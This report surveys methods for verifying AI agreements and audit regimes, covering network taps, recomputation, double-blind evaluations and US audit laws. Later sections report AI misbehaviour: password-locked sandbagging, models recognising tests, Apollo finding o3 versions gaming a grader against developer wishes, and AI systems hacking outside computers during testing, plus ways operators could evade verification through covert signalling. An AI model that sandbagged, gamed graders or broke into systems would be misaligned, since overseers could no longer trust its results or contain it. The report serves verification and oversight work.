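**Power measurement.** Recomputation could make electricity meter readings more informative, because the sealed cluster could record how much energy the sampled blocks took on the same type of chip. If the building used far more energy than the declared work should have needed, the Verifier would have a reason to investigate. Normal consumption would prove little, since the operator could have declared more work than it did or run the work more efficiently than it declared.

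**Proof that memory was erased.** A secret training run has to store its half-finished model somewhere. If the operator regularly had to erase all memory, and could reload only approved data through the tap, the run would lose its progress each time. To check the erasure, the Verifier sends enough random numbers to fill the memory and later asks for them back. The machine can return them all only if it has kept nothing else.

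The operator might instead store the numbers elsewhere and fetch them when asked, so the Verifier also times the answers. According to MIRI, reading from a server's own main memory takes about 100 nanoseconds, compared with one or two microseconds from another server and several microseconds from a very fast storage drive. MIRI knows of no demonstration that timing over a network can distinguish one server's memory from another's. Unplugging the machines from each other during the test would avoid the problem.

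Baker and colleagues suggest that taps able to send data into a cluster might use the same kind of question to confirm that most of the cluster's memory holds the approved weights at a given moment.

**Limits on outgoing data.** Serving a model produces text, which takes up little space, whereas training across many machines normally requires them to exchange very large updates. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes groups of 128 chips with fast connections to each other but a very slow connection to everything else. If each chip produced 2,000 tokens a second at 4 bytes per token, the group would need to send about 1 megabyte a second. At that speed, sending one full update to a trillion-parameter model would take more than 11 days, at one byte per parameter.

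The limit would require some changes to normal service. Chat services often wrap each token in about 200 bytes of formatting, which the operator would have to add after the slow connection. A cheat could also get around the limit by compressing the updates that machines exchange during training, or by exchanging them less often. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* expresses doubt that such limits would hold up, given likely progress in training across distant machines. Regularly erasing what the machines store would help, because machines that rarely exchange updates have to store more progress in between.

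### Amodo's pilot

*AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, a post from the second half of 2026, describes a pilot recomputation system from Amodo, a hardware engineering firm. The system combines network taps with DiFR on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips. Amodo is also working on tap design, packet hashing, power analysis and memory erasure. Lucid Computing, a startup also featured in the post, has a separate testbed.

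The post gives no error rates or costs for the pilot. The most useful result would be the share of honest blocks that fail to match on a real rack, since this determines how many re-runs a Verifier needs. A firm that controls the whole rack can measure that share without a treaty.

*Memory Wipes* describes Amodo's early experiments on a tray of H200s, aimed at erasing memory in minutes, and warns that a small amount may be impossible to wipe. Users can't see the details of a device's memory, which makes it harder to erase. An initial test reportedly took about 24 hours for a whole rack and left more than 100 terabytes unwiped, enough to hold many copies of a large model. MIRI expects that wiping storage drives would take hours, compared with tens of minutes for the chips' working memory, so keeping the drives outside the monitored racks might help.

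### Replacing the re-run with a mathematical proof

A zero-knowledge proof could make the sealed cluster unnecessary. It lets anyone check that a calculation is correct without seeing the secret data used in it. The operator would commit to the approved model once, then prove that this model produced the sampled replies. MIRI regards such proofs as a possible replacement for re-running if they mature.

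Proofs of model outputs have become much faster to produce. In 2025, Karvonen and colleagues cited an estimate of about 18 days to prove a 2,000-token reply from a model with 13 billion parameters. FlashProve, Anthropic's prototype, works on a model with 400 billion parameters. Help Net Security reports that it processes about 110 tokens a second on one H100 chip, or about nine seconds for a request of 1,024 tokens. The operator must also commit to the model, which takes about 39 minutes, but one commitment covers roughly 16 million requests.

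Proving every request this way would still take a great deal of computation, but a Verifier needs proofs only for a sample. At FlashProve's speed, proving 2,995 sampled requests of 1,024 tokens each would take less than eight hours on a single H100, a negligible share of the compute at a site with 7.2 million chip-hours a month.

A bigger obstacle is that FlashProve proves a version of the model that calculates with whole numbers, whereas companies normally serve one that rounds decimals. Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that when the researchers compared 192 ordinary replies with the whole-number version, none matched its top-ranked token at every position. An honest operator would therefore have to serve the whole-number version or accept a looser check that proves less.

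The software also needs more scrutiny before rival states could rely on it. The team used a proof assistant to establish the protocol's security properties, but does not guarantee that the paper, the checked protocol and the running code match. It has not formally verified the program that generates the proofs, and a mistake there could leak an operator's secrets.

#### Proving ordinary calculations

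Liang Song, an independent researcher, tries to avoid the mismatch by proving a random sample of the steps in the model's ordinary calculations, with a tolerance for rounding. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) reports no wrongful rejections in about 3.8 million measurements of honest work. One proof for a small model (0.6 billion parameters) took about 450 seconds of GPU time.

This approach also has a large gap, because at the default setting a provider could skip just under half of the computation for every reply and still pass. Lowering that share to 10 per cent would require 2,073 samples per proof instead of 315, making the proof about 6.6 times as much work. Song designed the system to catch a provider that substitutes a cheaper model. The default may be adequate for that, but it would be far too loose for a Verifier trying to account for nearly all of a site's chip-hours.

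*Sable* (2026) proves a model's calculations exactly, but its main proof is not zero-knowledge. If an operator used it with secret weights, the weights would leak after about 20,000 proofs, or around seven months at 2,995 proofs a month. For now, *Sable* is suitable for models whose weights are already public.

None of these proofs covers the rest of the chips' work, so the Verifier would still need taps to check that no other traffic had left the building. Song points out that a proof also does not show which GPU did the calculation.

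### Encryption, scale and traffic that misses the tap

Secure data centres often encrypt their internal traffic, so a tap may be able to commit only to encrypted data. Cankaya and colleagues would have the operator store the keys and release them to the sealed cluster later. Because an operator free to choose its own keys could hide messages in them, the researchers suggest generating the keys jointly, as with the random numbers for the packets. A device from the Verifier would then help make the keys that protect the operator's traffic, and an operator worried about spies might well refuse. The alternative is to leave a stretch of internal cable unencrypted, which also weakens security.

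Scale makes recording traffic difficult mainly for training. A group of a few hundred chips can serve a model without sending much to other groups, so a tap at the group's edge captures nearly everything relevant. Large training runs involve thousands of chips exchanging data at high speed. To check a declared training run, the parties would have to tap the edge of the entire cluster, or tap its internal links and record random samples. Amodo is testing whether simple splitters work at these speeds. Baker and colleagues think that tapping individual chips' connections would be very difficult, and that taps further out are more feasible but reveal less.

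Nobody has tested the full design, even at the edge of a data centre. Cankaya and colleagues' simulation handled about 39 megabits a second, while a typical link there carries 100 gigabits, about 2,500 times as much. They point out that other researchers have built devices that clean traffic at the higher speed, but MIRI notes that these devices used reprogrammable switches and that a treaty would probably need a purpose-built circuit.

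Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months, with the parts costing less than the salaries. The cost for a full data centre is harder to estimate. MIRI's estimate assumes that total traffic is no more than about 100 times the traffic from users' requests, and MIRI lists the real mix of traffic as an open question.

The approach also depends on the tapped cables being the only way for data to leave. An operator that controls the building could try to send data by radio, through the power lines or through changes in heat, and a technician could carry a drive out of the building. Guards, inspections and sensors would have to close off these routes. Taps would not help with a hidden data centre.

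Some secret work needs to send out very little data. An operator could run a forbidden experiment inside the building and signal the result by interrupting replies at chosen points and blaming hardware faults. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that a cluster of 200,000 GPUs could send about 1,000 bits a day this way without exceeding the normal failure rate. That is enough for a sentence saying whether the experiment worked, though far too little to send out a model.

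## Testing secret models with secret tests

Network taps and re-runs can show that the approved model answered the users, but not that it deserved its approval. In the data-centre claim, approval presumably depended on the model passing evaluations, so the Verifier also has to know that those evaluations were sound and that the model passed them.

The developer will not share its model's weights with the evaluator, who will not reveal the test questions. Harack gives two reasons for keeping the questions secret. A test of what a model knows about biological weapons may itself contain that knowledge, and a developer who has seen the questions can train the model to pass the test.

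Questions can also leak by accident if a developer stores them and they end up in its training data. According to *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026), an analysis of 31 models found strong evidence of leaked test questions in about half of them.

The evaluator normally takes the risk, because it sends its questions to the developer's servers in plain text and relies on the developer's promise not to keep them. As far as Trask and colleagues know, no outside evaluator has received a frontier model's weights to protect a test. A promise may be enough between a company and an auditor it works with regularly, but not between rival states.

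### The 2024 demonstration

In 2024 three organisations tried out a way for both sides to keep their secrets. They were OpenMined, a nonprofit that writes software for computing on private data; the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests AI models; and Anthropic. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, reports on the experiment.

Anthropic held the model and UK AISI held the test, but both used public substitutes for their secret material. Anthropic used GPT-2, an old model, in place of its own models, and UK AISI used five rows of CAMEL-bio, a set of biology questions, in place of its confidential tests.

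Each organisation kept its file on its own server, next to a fake version with the same format and invented contents. A researcher from either side could use the fakes to write the evaluation code without seeing the real model or questions. The researcher then submitted the code, with rules about what data it could use, how it would run and who would receive the result.

Staff on both sides read all the code and signed it. The code ran in an enclave, a machine protected by confidential computing. The enclave was a rented Microsoft server with an Nvidia H100. Attestation services from Microsoft and Nvidia checked what software it was running. The two servers sent the real model and the real questions to the enclave only after both approvals, over encrypted channels. The program asked the model the questions and sent the result to the researcher who had started it. Then the enclave shut down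 and deleted everything else.

UK AISI never received the model's weights, and Anthropic never received the test questions. But the researcher could see the model's whole architecture (the design of its network). This was harmless with GPT-2, but a commercial developer would treat the design as a trade secret.

The process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds with everyone on the same call. Transferring the files, running the test and returning the result took 71 seconds of that, and people spent the rest preparing and approving the computation.

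The demonstration showed that two organisations could agree on a computation and carry it out together. It did not test whether the enclave would withstand an attack, and its five questions are little evidence about large evaluations. The nonprofit OpenMined acknowledges in *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* that it had not yet achieved the main goal of protecting two organisations' actual secrets.

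### A test of a real commercial model

OpenMined and its partners reached that goal in August 2026 with Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a small commercial model from Google DeepMind. AVERI, a research institute for AI auditing, tested the model with questions from AILuminate, a safety test by the benchmarking organisation MLCommons. The questions covered dangers such as chemical weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm, and came from a reserve that no model had ever processed. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a second test with its own secret questions about harmful content.

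This time the parties could not read all of each other's code, because Google's program for running Gemini is secret and an evaluator's scoring program may be too. Trask and colleagues propose that the developer black out the secret passages. Any program consists of elementary operations, such as adding two tables of numbers, that reveal nothing by themselves. A tool checks that the blacked-out passages use only operations from an agreed list, none of which can send data out, so the evaluator can approve the code without reading those passages.

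The list restricts where the data can go, but not what the hidden code computes. A dishonest developer could still include hidden code that makes the model refuse dangerous requests more often during the test than when customers use it.

The pilot also fell short of the design. AVERI accepted that it could not inspect or check all of Gemini's software, because Google would have had to rebuild it from open components, which was too much work. Outsiders could not reproduce every build of the enclave's operating system. Google also owned the machines, and its own service signed and verified the attestation reports.

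*Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) states that Google cannot see the evaluator's prompts. AVERI relied partly on Google's own services for this assurance. That is reasonable for a voluntary audit, but a rival government would hardly accept it.

According to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), AVERI alone decrypted and graded the answers in its test, then gave Google a confidential report. Nobody published a score, so the public learned that the method works but not how safe Gemini is. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's industry ministry (ISED), advises evaluators to publish enough for others to understand and trust their results. Parties to a secret test would have to agree beforehand on what information that requires.

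Harack wrote in April 2026 that the 2024 demonstration's approach could be applied at scale today. The Gemini pilot supports this for small commercial models, since it needed only one H100 with 80 gigabytes of memory. A model with a trillion parameters, at one byte each, would need at least 13 such chips just to hold its weights. Trask and colleagues name larger clusters as their next step. The 2024 team warned that the timing of messages between chips in a cluster could leak a model's secrets.

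Legal agreements and code review were again the main bottleneck. A standard contract and a stock of code that lawyers and engineers had already approved would probably save more time than faster chips. NIST is collaborating with OpenMined on evaluations that use the same software, partly to inform voluntary standards.

### Checking a test that nobody may read

The Verifier could use a hidden test to spy. In an example from Harack and colleagues, the Verifier uses its secret questions to find out whether the Prover's model recognises a particular camouflage pattern. The answer could reveal a weakness in the Prover's military. A hidden test may also be flawed and fail harmless models or pass dangerous ones.

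The Prover will therefore want a meta-evaluation, a check that the test measures what its owner says it measures. But if the meta-evaluation is also hidden, someone has to check that too, and so on without end. Harack and colleagues suggest ending the chain with open tests, which both sides could read in full and use as a reference for judging the hidden ones.

Suppose the Verifier declares that its 100 hidden questions measure knowledge of chemistry relevant to weapons. Suppose also that there is an open test on the same subject. In a neutral data centre, the parties run both tests on four versions of a public model that can read text and images. One is the original, one has had extra training in chemistry, one has had its chemistry knowledge removed, and one has had extra training on photographs of military vehicles. The table gives invented scores for the open test and for two tests that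 the Verifier might have submitted.

| Version of the public model | Open test | Honest hidden test | Dishonest hidden test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 35% | 31% | 44% |
| Extra training in chemistry | 62% | 57% | 45% |
| Chemistry knowledge removed | 14% | 12% | 43% |
| Extra training on military photographs | 34% | 31% | 81% |

The honest test is slightly harder than the open one, but its scores rise and fall with the model's knowledge of chemistry. Scores on the dishonest test hardly change with that knowledge, but they nearly double after the model is trained on military photographs, so the Prover can reject this test without seeing any of its questions.

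This comparison would miss a subtler trick, in which only five of the 100 questions were about camouflage. Training on military photographs would then raise the score by at most five points, which could easily be chance. Restricting the output would help, because a Verifier that learned only whether the Prover's model had passed the whole test could infer very little from five questions.

Harack and colleagues also suggest replacing random parts of a hidden test with open material. If the results then differed sharply from what the Verifier had declared, something would be wrong with the declaration. For this to work, the parties would have to specify very tightly what the questions look like and how the test scores them.

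A Verifier that knew the open test and the four models could design a dishonest test to behave well on them. This would be harder if the Verifier had to give the Prover a cryptographic commitment to its questions before the Prover revealed which models it would use. Each such surprise works only once, since the Verifier can prepare for it next time. Several states could also compare the results of their separate secret tests, or neutral experts could look at more of the content than either rival would show the other. Harack and colleagues propose these as research directions and do not claim to have solved the problem. A university group could start on it with public models by treating half of an existing open test as hidden.

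### What to publish and what to keep secret

The same reasoning suggests which parts of a testing system should be public. Harack and colleagues would build the infrastructure and procedures in the open as far as possible, so that both parties and outside experts could look for flaws. Any institution could write open tests. Each major state should also have its own tests, with at least some content that it never reveals to other states or the public.

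AILuminate already has both public and secret prompts. MLCommons has released 1,200 prompts to the public, while the full benchmark has more than 24,000, in twelve categories of hazard. Developers can see from the public prompts what kind of question to expect, and a meta-evaluation could use those prompts as its reference. Secret questions become less useful as they leak or become familiar, which is why MLCommons keeps a reserve. A state would also have to keep writing new ones.

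The United States is debating how much of its AI testing to make public. An executive order provides for a classified benchmark of models' cyber capabilities. Taylor (2026), in *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful*, wants the federal testing centre at NIST to publish a set of tests alongside the classified benchmark, starting with biodefence, child safety and the origin of synthetic material. Taylor answers the objection that published tests show an adversary what to evade by arguing that the encryption algorithms protecting federal systems are public, and that people trust those standards because NIST developed them in the open.

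The comparison with encryption supports publishing test methods more than publishing every question. An encryption algorithm can be public because its users keep the key secret. Some of the questions in a test for dangerous abilities have to stay secret in the same way.

### Testing the data, the code and the records of use

A test of the finished model covers only what the model does during the test. Harack and colleagues therefore want states to write tests for training data and usage records too. As with models, the Verifier's hidden program would examine the Prover's files in a neutral data centre.

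An agreement might ban training data that would help a model design biological weapons. The Verifier would have to keep its search criteria secret, or the Prover could reword banned material to avoid detection. The Verifier would also need evidence that the declared data, code and settings produced the model. Repeating random parts of the training run could provide this evidence. Even a model trained only on permitted data might work out something dangerous from widely known science.

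**Code.** Training code may be a developer's most sensitive secret, but a developer could also use it to cheat, for example by producing a model that hides most of its abilities unless a request contains a password. The Verifier would want to look for this, but every check on whether the code uses a certain method would reveal something about how the developer works. The Prover could refuse a check, though a refusal might look like guilt. Harack and colleagues do not know what the two sides would end up agreeing to, if anything.

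They do suggest two experiments that reveal less. One is to train small models with the secret code on public data, to estimate how quickly models improve with scale under that code. The other is to train a model with public code on a random part of the secret data, to check that the data is what the Prover declared. If both experiments predicted a much stronger model than the one the Prover submitted, the Verifier would have reason to suspect hidden abilities.

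The Verifier could run hidden tests on the blocks of requests and replies sampled for recomputation, for instance to check whether the model had helped with weapons design. Some of these records would be very sensitive, especially if a government had made the requests. Harack and colleagues suggest that the parties could agree on a delay between use and inspection, and shorten it over the years as they gained confidence.

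Outsiders could also test unfinished versions of a model. Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI, proposed this in July 2026, according to MINT Research. Evaluators would get access to the unfinished versions, the training data and a record of how the developer responded to warning signs. Apollo expects that a tendency to scheme could appear midway through training and then become hidden before release.

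Apollo's own experiment supports only part of this. It used versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training run that included no safety training. In one scenario about breaking a promise, an early version did what the grader would reward, against the developer's wishes, 40 per cent of the time, and a late version did so 87 per cent of the time. The tendency did change during training, but because it grew, a test of the late version would have found it.

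### What a passed test leaves open

Users often discover new abilities in a model months after its release. A test result is therefore a lower bound on what the model can do, even when the developer is honest. A dishonest developer could train the model to underperform on tests, which researchers call sandbagging. Evaluators try to bring out hidden abilities with better prompts or extra training, but Harack and colleagues warn that a developer might hide an ability behind a password so well that these methods have nothing to amplify. As one precaution, they mention capping models somewhat below the smallest size that experts think could pose a serious threat.

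Secrecy also doesn't stop a model from recognising a test. A hundred requests for help with nerve agents look nothing like ordinary traffic, even if the model has never seen those questions. To make the test harder to recognise, the Verifier could mix its questions with genuine requests from the records of use. Apollo's proposal would also help, because evaluators could examine how a model behaved on the tasks it was trained on, not only on tasks they had written.

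A developer could submit a weaker model for testing than the one it actually uses. To prevent this, MIRI's *Summary* of ways to verify AI agreements suggests requiring proof that the weights and code in the test match those used in training or deployment. In the data-centre claim, the commitment to the tested weights would have to match the one used when the parties re-ran samples of the work. *Double Blind Evals* describes no such comparison between the Gemini model in the enclave and the one serving Google's customers.

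Matching the weights is not enough, because a developer can change a model's behaviour with standing instructions, filters and tools. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes a Microsoft service that publishes its approved versions of the model, the software running the model and the standing instructions. Users can check all three through attestation, and a Verifier would want to check at least these.

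Evaluators have not yet agreed on how to test such combinations. UK AISI reports that the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government testing institutes from several countries, agreed at a meeting in San Diego that evaluators should test whole AI systems as well as models, but found no settled best practice for doing so. The network's *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026) covers only automated evaluations, in which another language model often grades the answers. Automated grading would suit a neutral data centre, since no person would have to read either side's secrets. But the grading model can make mistakes too, so the meta-evaluation would have to cover it. MIRI thinks that AI capabilities are still outpacing evaluators' ability to test them, and that evaluators might catch up if an agreement slowed development.

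Some tests have become dangerous. Taylor recounts that systems from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta each hacked outsiders' computers during testing in 2026. In one case, a system using OpenAI's models broke into the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of cyber capabilities. Hugging Face contained the breach five days before OpenAI linked the intrusion to its own testing. In September, UK AISI found that, in simulations, GPT-6 Astra attacked software supply chains without authorization.

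A testing facility therefore has to contain the model as well as protect the secrets. Trask and colleagues speculate that an enclave could halt automatically if a model altered its own software, which would require repeated attestation during the test. Cutting the outside connection would be a simpler safeguard, but the facility could not run tests that need the live internet.

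## Laws, standards and pledges that create work for independent auditors

Google chose to let outsiders test Gemini and could refuse next time. A law or public pledge committing companies to audits would make such checks routine, and the companies would have to pay someone to carry them out.

Supporters of mandatory audits expect this demand to build verification capacity. A steady income lets auditing organisations hire and train staff. After a few audits, the staff know which records to ask for, the lawyers have a standard contract, and auditors and companies have agreed how an outsider can examine secret material. A government that later wanted to verify a wider agreement could hire these people and adopt their methods. Most expertise in frontier AI safety is inside the companies that build the models. An August article in Fortune (2026) argues that a federal audit law would draw engineers,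 cybersecurity researchers and auditors into independent work. Insurers might follow, since they now have no trusted outside assessment of catastrophic risks.

IFP estimates that barely 50 people work on technical AI verification, so even modest demand for auditors would matter. If six companies each needed an audit team of ten, they would need 60 people in total. But auditing a company's safety procedures takes different skills from building a network tap, so the benefit to verification depends on what the audits examine.

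### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the administration's term for AI). Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes four layers of oversight: controls on the models, an internal team that checks the controls, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and a board committee that receives everyone's reports.

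The first deadlines were set on 3 December. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that each company is to hire its outside auditor by 31 December 2026 and have minimum internal standards for its controls by 31 January 2027. The auditors may therefore start work a month before there are any standards to audit against, and they have no deadline for finishing.

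Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that the accord names no common auditor or single testing method, although the companies agreed to meet regularly to develop standards. Six auditors could therefore do quite different work. Trump called the voluntary accord morally binding, but a company could arguably keep its promise by hiring a sympathetic consultant for a week.

One part of the accord does call for technical work. The companies promised controls to "ensure models do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways", according to the White House statement in Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. An auditor would have to test such controls, not just read a policy. It might put a model in a test environment with a deliberate gap and check whether the company's monitoring raises an alarm.

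### Annual audits in Illinois

Illinois was the first American state to require outside audits of frontier AI developers. Governor JB Pritzker signed the law on 6 July 2026, and the audit duty starts on 1 January 2028. The duty applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue whose models took more than 10²⁶ calculations to train (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*).

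The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires each of these developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon. Once a year, an independent auditor checks whether the developer has met the Act's requirements, which include following its own framework. The auditor can see all the materials it reasonably needs, but the developer may require the auditor to work on the premises and may restrict note-taking. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it.

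The developer therefore writes much of the standard that the auditor applies. If the developer's framework promises to ask every new model 20 questions about biological weapons, the auditor can check whether the developer asked them and acted on the answers, but the audit mostly doesn't cover whether 20 questions were enough.

### Licensed verifiers under the FRONTIER Act

The *FRONTIER Act*, a bill that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in the U.S. House in July 2026, addresses that weakness. It would require a compliance audit much like the Illinois one. The very largest developers would also have to retain an "independent verification organization" licensed by the Commerce Department.

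This verifier would judge whether the developer's precautions were adequate, so it would have to decide whether 20 questions were enough. The bill defines adequate precautions as those that make a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. There is no agreed way to measure either the benefits or the risk, so two competent verifiers could easily disagree.

The verifier would report to the government and the developer at the same time, at least every six months. The developer would have 14 days to respond to the verifier's recommendations, and the verifier would then have seven days to state whether the response was adequate. If the verifier found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce, who could suspend the model's development or use.

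To get a licence, an organisation would submit its proposed tests and methods and show that it was independent of the AI industry. Methods could vary between verifiers. Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, prefers this approach to writing detailed technical standards into law, because methods can then change as the technology does. The table compares the duties that the three instruments create or would create.

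| | White House accord | Illinois law | FRONTIER Act as introduced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies covered | Six signatories | Frontier developers with over $500 million in annual revenue | Frontier developers with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years |
| Auditor | Independent auditor or evaluator | Independent third party with relevant expertise | Licensed verification organisation |
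| Access | No terms announced | All materials reasonably necessary | Unredacted materials, records, staff and systems, as reasonably necessary |
| Standard | Whether the company's controls work | The Act and the company's own framework | Whether precautions against catastrophe are adequate |
| Start | Hire by 31 December 2026 | 1 January 2028 | Within a year of the first licence |
| Maximum penalty | None | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million per violation per day |

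For a developer just above the Illinois revenue threshold, $3 million is about 0.6 per cent of annual revenue. Under the federal bill, a developer that refused to retain a verifier could owe $365 million after a year.

#### Whether the bill will pass

LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists the bill as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. As introduced, it would stop states from imposing new audit duties on AI developers. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names the Illinois law among that clause's targets. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that Trahan's 19 November outline would instead let more protective state laws stand, but that she had not released the full text.

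The current Congress ends in January 2027, and any bill not passed by then has to start again. Representative Ted Lieu, who is about to join the House Democratic leadership, is drafting a separate bill on testing, auditing and disclosure, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Neither the Utah legislator Doug Fiefia nor the privacy advocate Alan Butler expected a comprehensive federal law within a year when they spoke on a panel described in Keith's *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (2026).

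Even if Congress passed the bill quickly, audits by licensed verifiers would take time to begin. The Commerce Department would have 180 days to write the licensing rules, and developers would then have up to a year from the first licence to retain a verifier. If the bill passed in July 2027, developers might not be required to have a verifier until the end of 2028 or later.

The Illinois date is firmer, unless Congress overrides it. The state law lets a developer comply by meeting equivalent federal rules, including audit rules, so one audit might satisfy both state and federal requirements. Levi and colleagues suggest that developers consider a trial audit before the law requires one. Trial audits would bring some paid work forward to 2027.

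### Rules in Europe and China

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, but does not require outsiders to do it. Companies can sign the 2025 Code of Practice as one way to show that they comply with the Act. Those that sign agree to have independent evaluators test their riskiest models, with two main exceptions. One is for a model similar to another that is already known to be safe enough. The other is for a developer that has looked for a qualified evaluator and failed to find one, so a shortage of evaluators weakens the rule.

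In China the state does the checking. Under rules from 2023, companies that offer generative AI services that can influence public opinion must carry out a security assessment and file with the internet regulator. A 2024 technical standard lets a company assess itself or hire a third party. Unlike the three American instruments, the standard sets numerical pass marks. The company must draw at least 1,000 questions from a test bank, and at least 90 per cent of the answers must be acceptable. Much of this testing concerns forbidden content, including political content. The work trains people to test models at scale, but gives them little practice in checking a company or government that might be hiding something.

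### How much an auditor gets to see

"Independently audited" could describe two weeks of reading policy documents or a year with access to the company's computers. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), the nonprofit that tested Gemini, has proposed four "AI Assurance Levels" to distinguish such cases. They range from a time-limited audit of a system to continuous verification that should remain reliable even if the company tries to deceive the auditor.

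A law or contract could name the level it required, and readers of the audit report would know how much to trust it. AVERI's Gemini test would fall well short of the top level because it relied partly on Google's own services. An agreement between rival states would need something like the top level, which nobody can yet provide for a frontier developer.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has proposed placing evaluators inside AI laboratories. Evaluators who worked there every day could follow a training run as it happened, whereas an auditor who came once a year might see only the final version and miss changes during training like those Apollo found in o3. Resident evaluators could come to depend on the goodwill of the people around them, but fixed terms and salaries from outside the company would reduce this risk.

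The federal bill's licensed verifiers would partly resemble resident evaluators. They would monitor developers continuously and issue an extra report within seven days if they decided that an earlier favourable finding no longer held.

### Who writes the standards

The Illinois law tells auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", but frontier AI auditing is too new to have many. At the December panel, Matt Schruers, head of the Computer and Communications Industry Association, a technology trade group, argued that lawmakers must first define what an audit measures, and suggested drawing on bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO).

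ISO has a standard for how an organisation manages AI, and another for the bodies that certify organisations against it. The standards cover procedures, such as assigning responsibility for a risk and setting how often managers review it. They do not specify how to test whether a model can help with a cyberattack, or how to check that the tested model is the one customers use.

AVERI, NIST and the international network of government testing institutes are each working on parts of that problem, and the accord's six signatories are to develop their own standards. The FRONTIER Act would have the Commerce Department set minimum requirements for assessments. These groups could easily produce incompatible rules, but they could also agree on a common way to record results while the tests continued to change.

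Such a record might contain the cryptographic string that identifies the model, the software and settings around it, the version of the test, the result, and the signatures of the tester and the machine. A company could show the record to a customer, and an auditor in Illinois could use it to check that the company had tested the model it released. A treaty Verifier could compare the string with the one obtained from the data centre's network taps to see whether the model serving users was the one that passed.

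A rival government would still want to repeat the test in a neutral data centre, but with a shared format it would know exactly what to repeat, and companies would already be keeping the necessary records. Companies could also save money by preparing one set of evidence for several purposes.

The Illinois law and the federal bill both require machine-readable summaries of risk assessments, to make claims about models easier to verify. Neither defines the format, so a standards body or nonprofit could propose one before the Illinois requirements take effect.

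### When the company pays its auditor

The accord, the Illinois law and the federal bill all leave the company to hire its own auditor. An auditor that reports a serious failing may lose the contract, and it could struggle to find another client because there are so few frontier developers. Fiefia told the December panel that Utah lawmakers were considering how to prevent such conflicts of interest without expanding government.

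Illinois forbids the auditor and the developer from having a financial interest in each other, and forbids payment that depends on the audit's result. These rules prevent the most blatant abuses, but the auditor may still want to please the company in order to be hired again the next year.

The federal bill would also require the government to revoke a verifier's licence if models it had approved turned out to lack adequate protection, unless the verifier had recommended adequate fixes and the developer had failed to make them. Fathom, a nonprofit that supports the bill, argues that this would make competing verifiers accountable for real-world outcomes. But catastrophes are rare, so a lenient verifier could keep its licence for years by luck. The government could catch some of these verifiers earlier by ordering a second assessment and comparing its findings with the first one's.

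The bill also shields licensed verifiers from lawsuits over catastrophes involving the models they assess, except in cases of wilful misconduct that causes death or serious injury. A small organisation might not dare to assess a frontier model without this protection, but it also removes a reason for verifiers to be careful.

A stronger remedy would be for a public agency to assign the auditors and pay them from a levy on developers. An auditor would then no longer lose its contract for writing a harsh report. The levy has a partial precedent in Illinois, which already allows its emergency management agency to charge large developers for the cost of administering the law. The agency would need enough expertise to choose auditors well, and Utah's legislators hope to avoid that expansion of government.

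### Audits that consist of paperwork

An auditor could also fulfil many of its duties by reading policies and interviewing managers. The competence Illinois requires includes experience "employing or contracting with" specialists in frontier model safety, so an accountancy firm with a few outside consultants might qualify. Such audits would create jobs but teach few people how to verify anything technical.

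The federal bill is better on this point, because applicants for a licence would have to describe their tests, metrics and technical staff. It would also give the verifier access to the developer's systems, and the verifier would have to report any important limits on that access. Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reports that some in the industry objected to the "aggressive auditing regime" in a June draft that preceded the bill. The six signatories of the accord don't need to wait for Congress, and could write technical testing and a minimum level of access into the contracts they are due to sign this month.

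Companies could also start keeping better records. Germer (2026), in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, warns that without records made at the time and truly independent verification, oversight begins too late. An auditor reading a 2027 log in 2028 may not be able to tell whether someone rewrote it the week before. If the company had sent the auditor a cryptographic commitment to its logs every week, the auditor could detect any later change. This would cost very little and give auditors practice with a technique that AI agreements between states are likely to need.

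### A market that newcomers cannot enter

Licensing might limit the field to a few established firms that can afford a long application. If only two or three verifiers had licences, the government might also hesitate to revoke one, since developers would have few others to hire.

Independence rules are also difficult to set because most of the experts work for AI companies. A strict rule could exclude many of the people best able to do the job, while a loose one could let people assess former colleagues they may hope to work with again.

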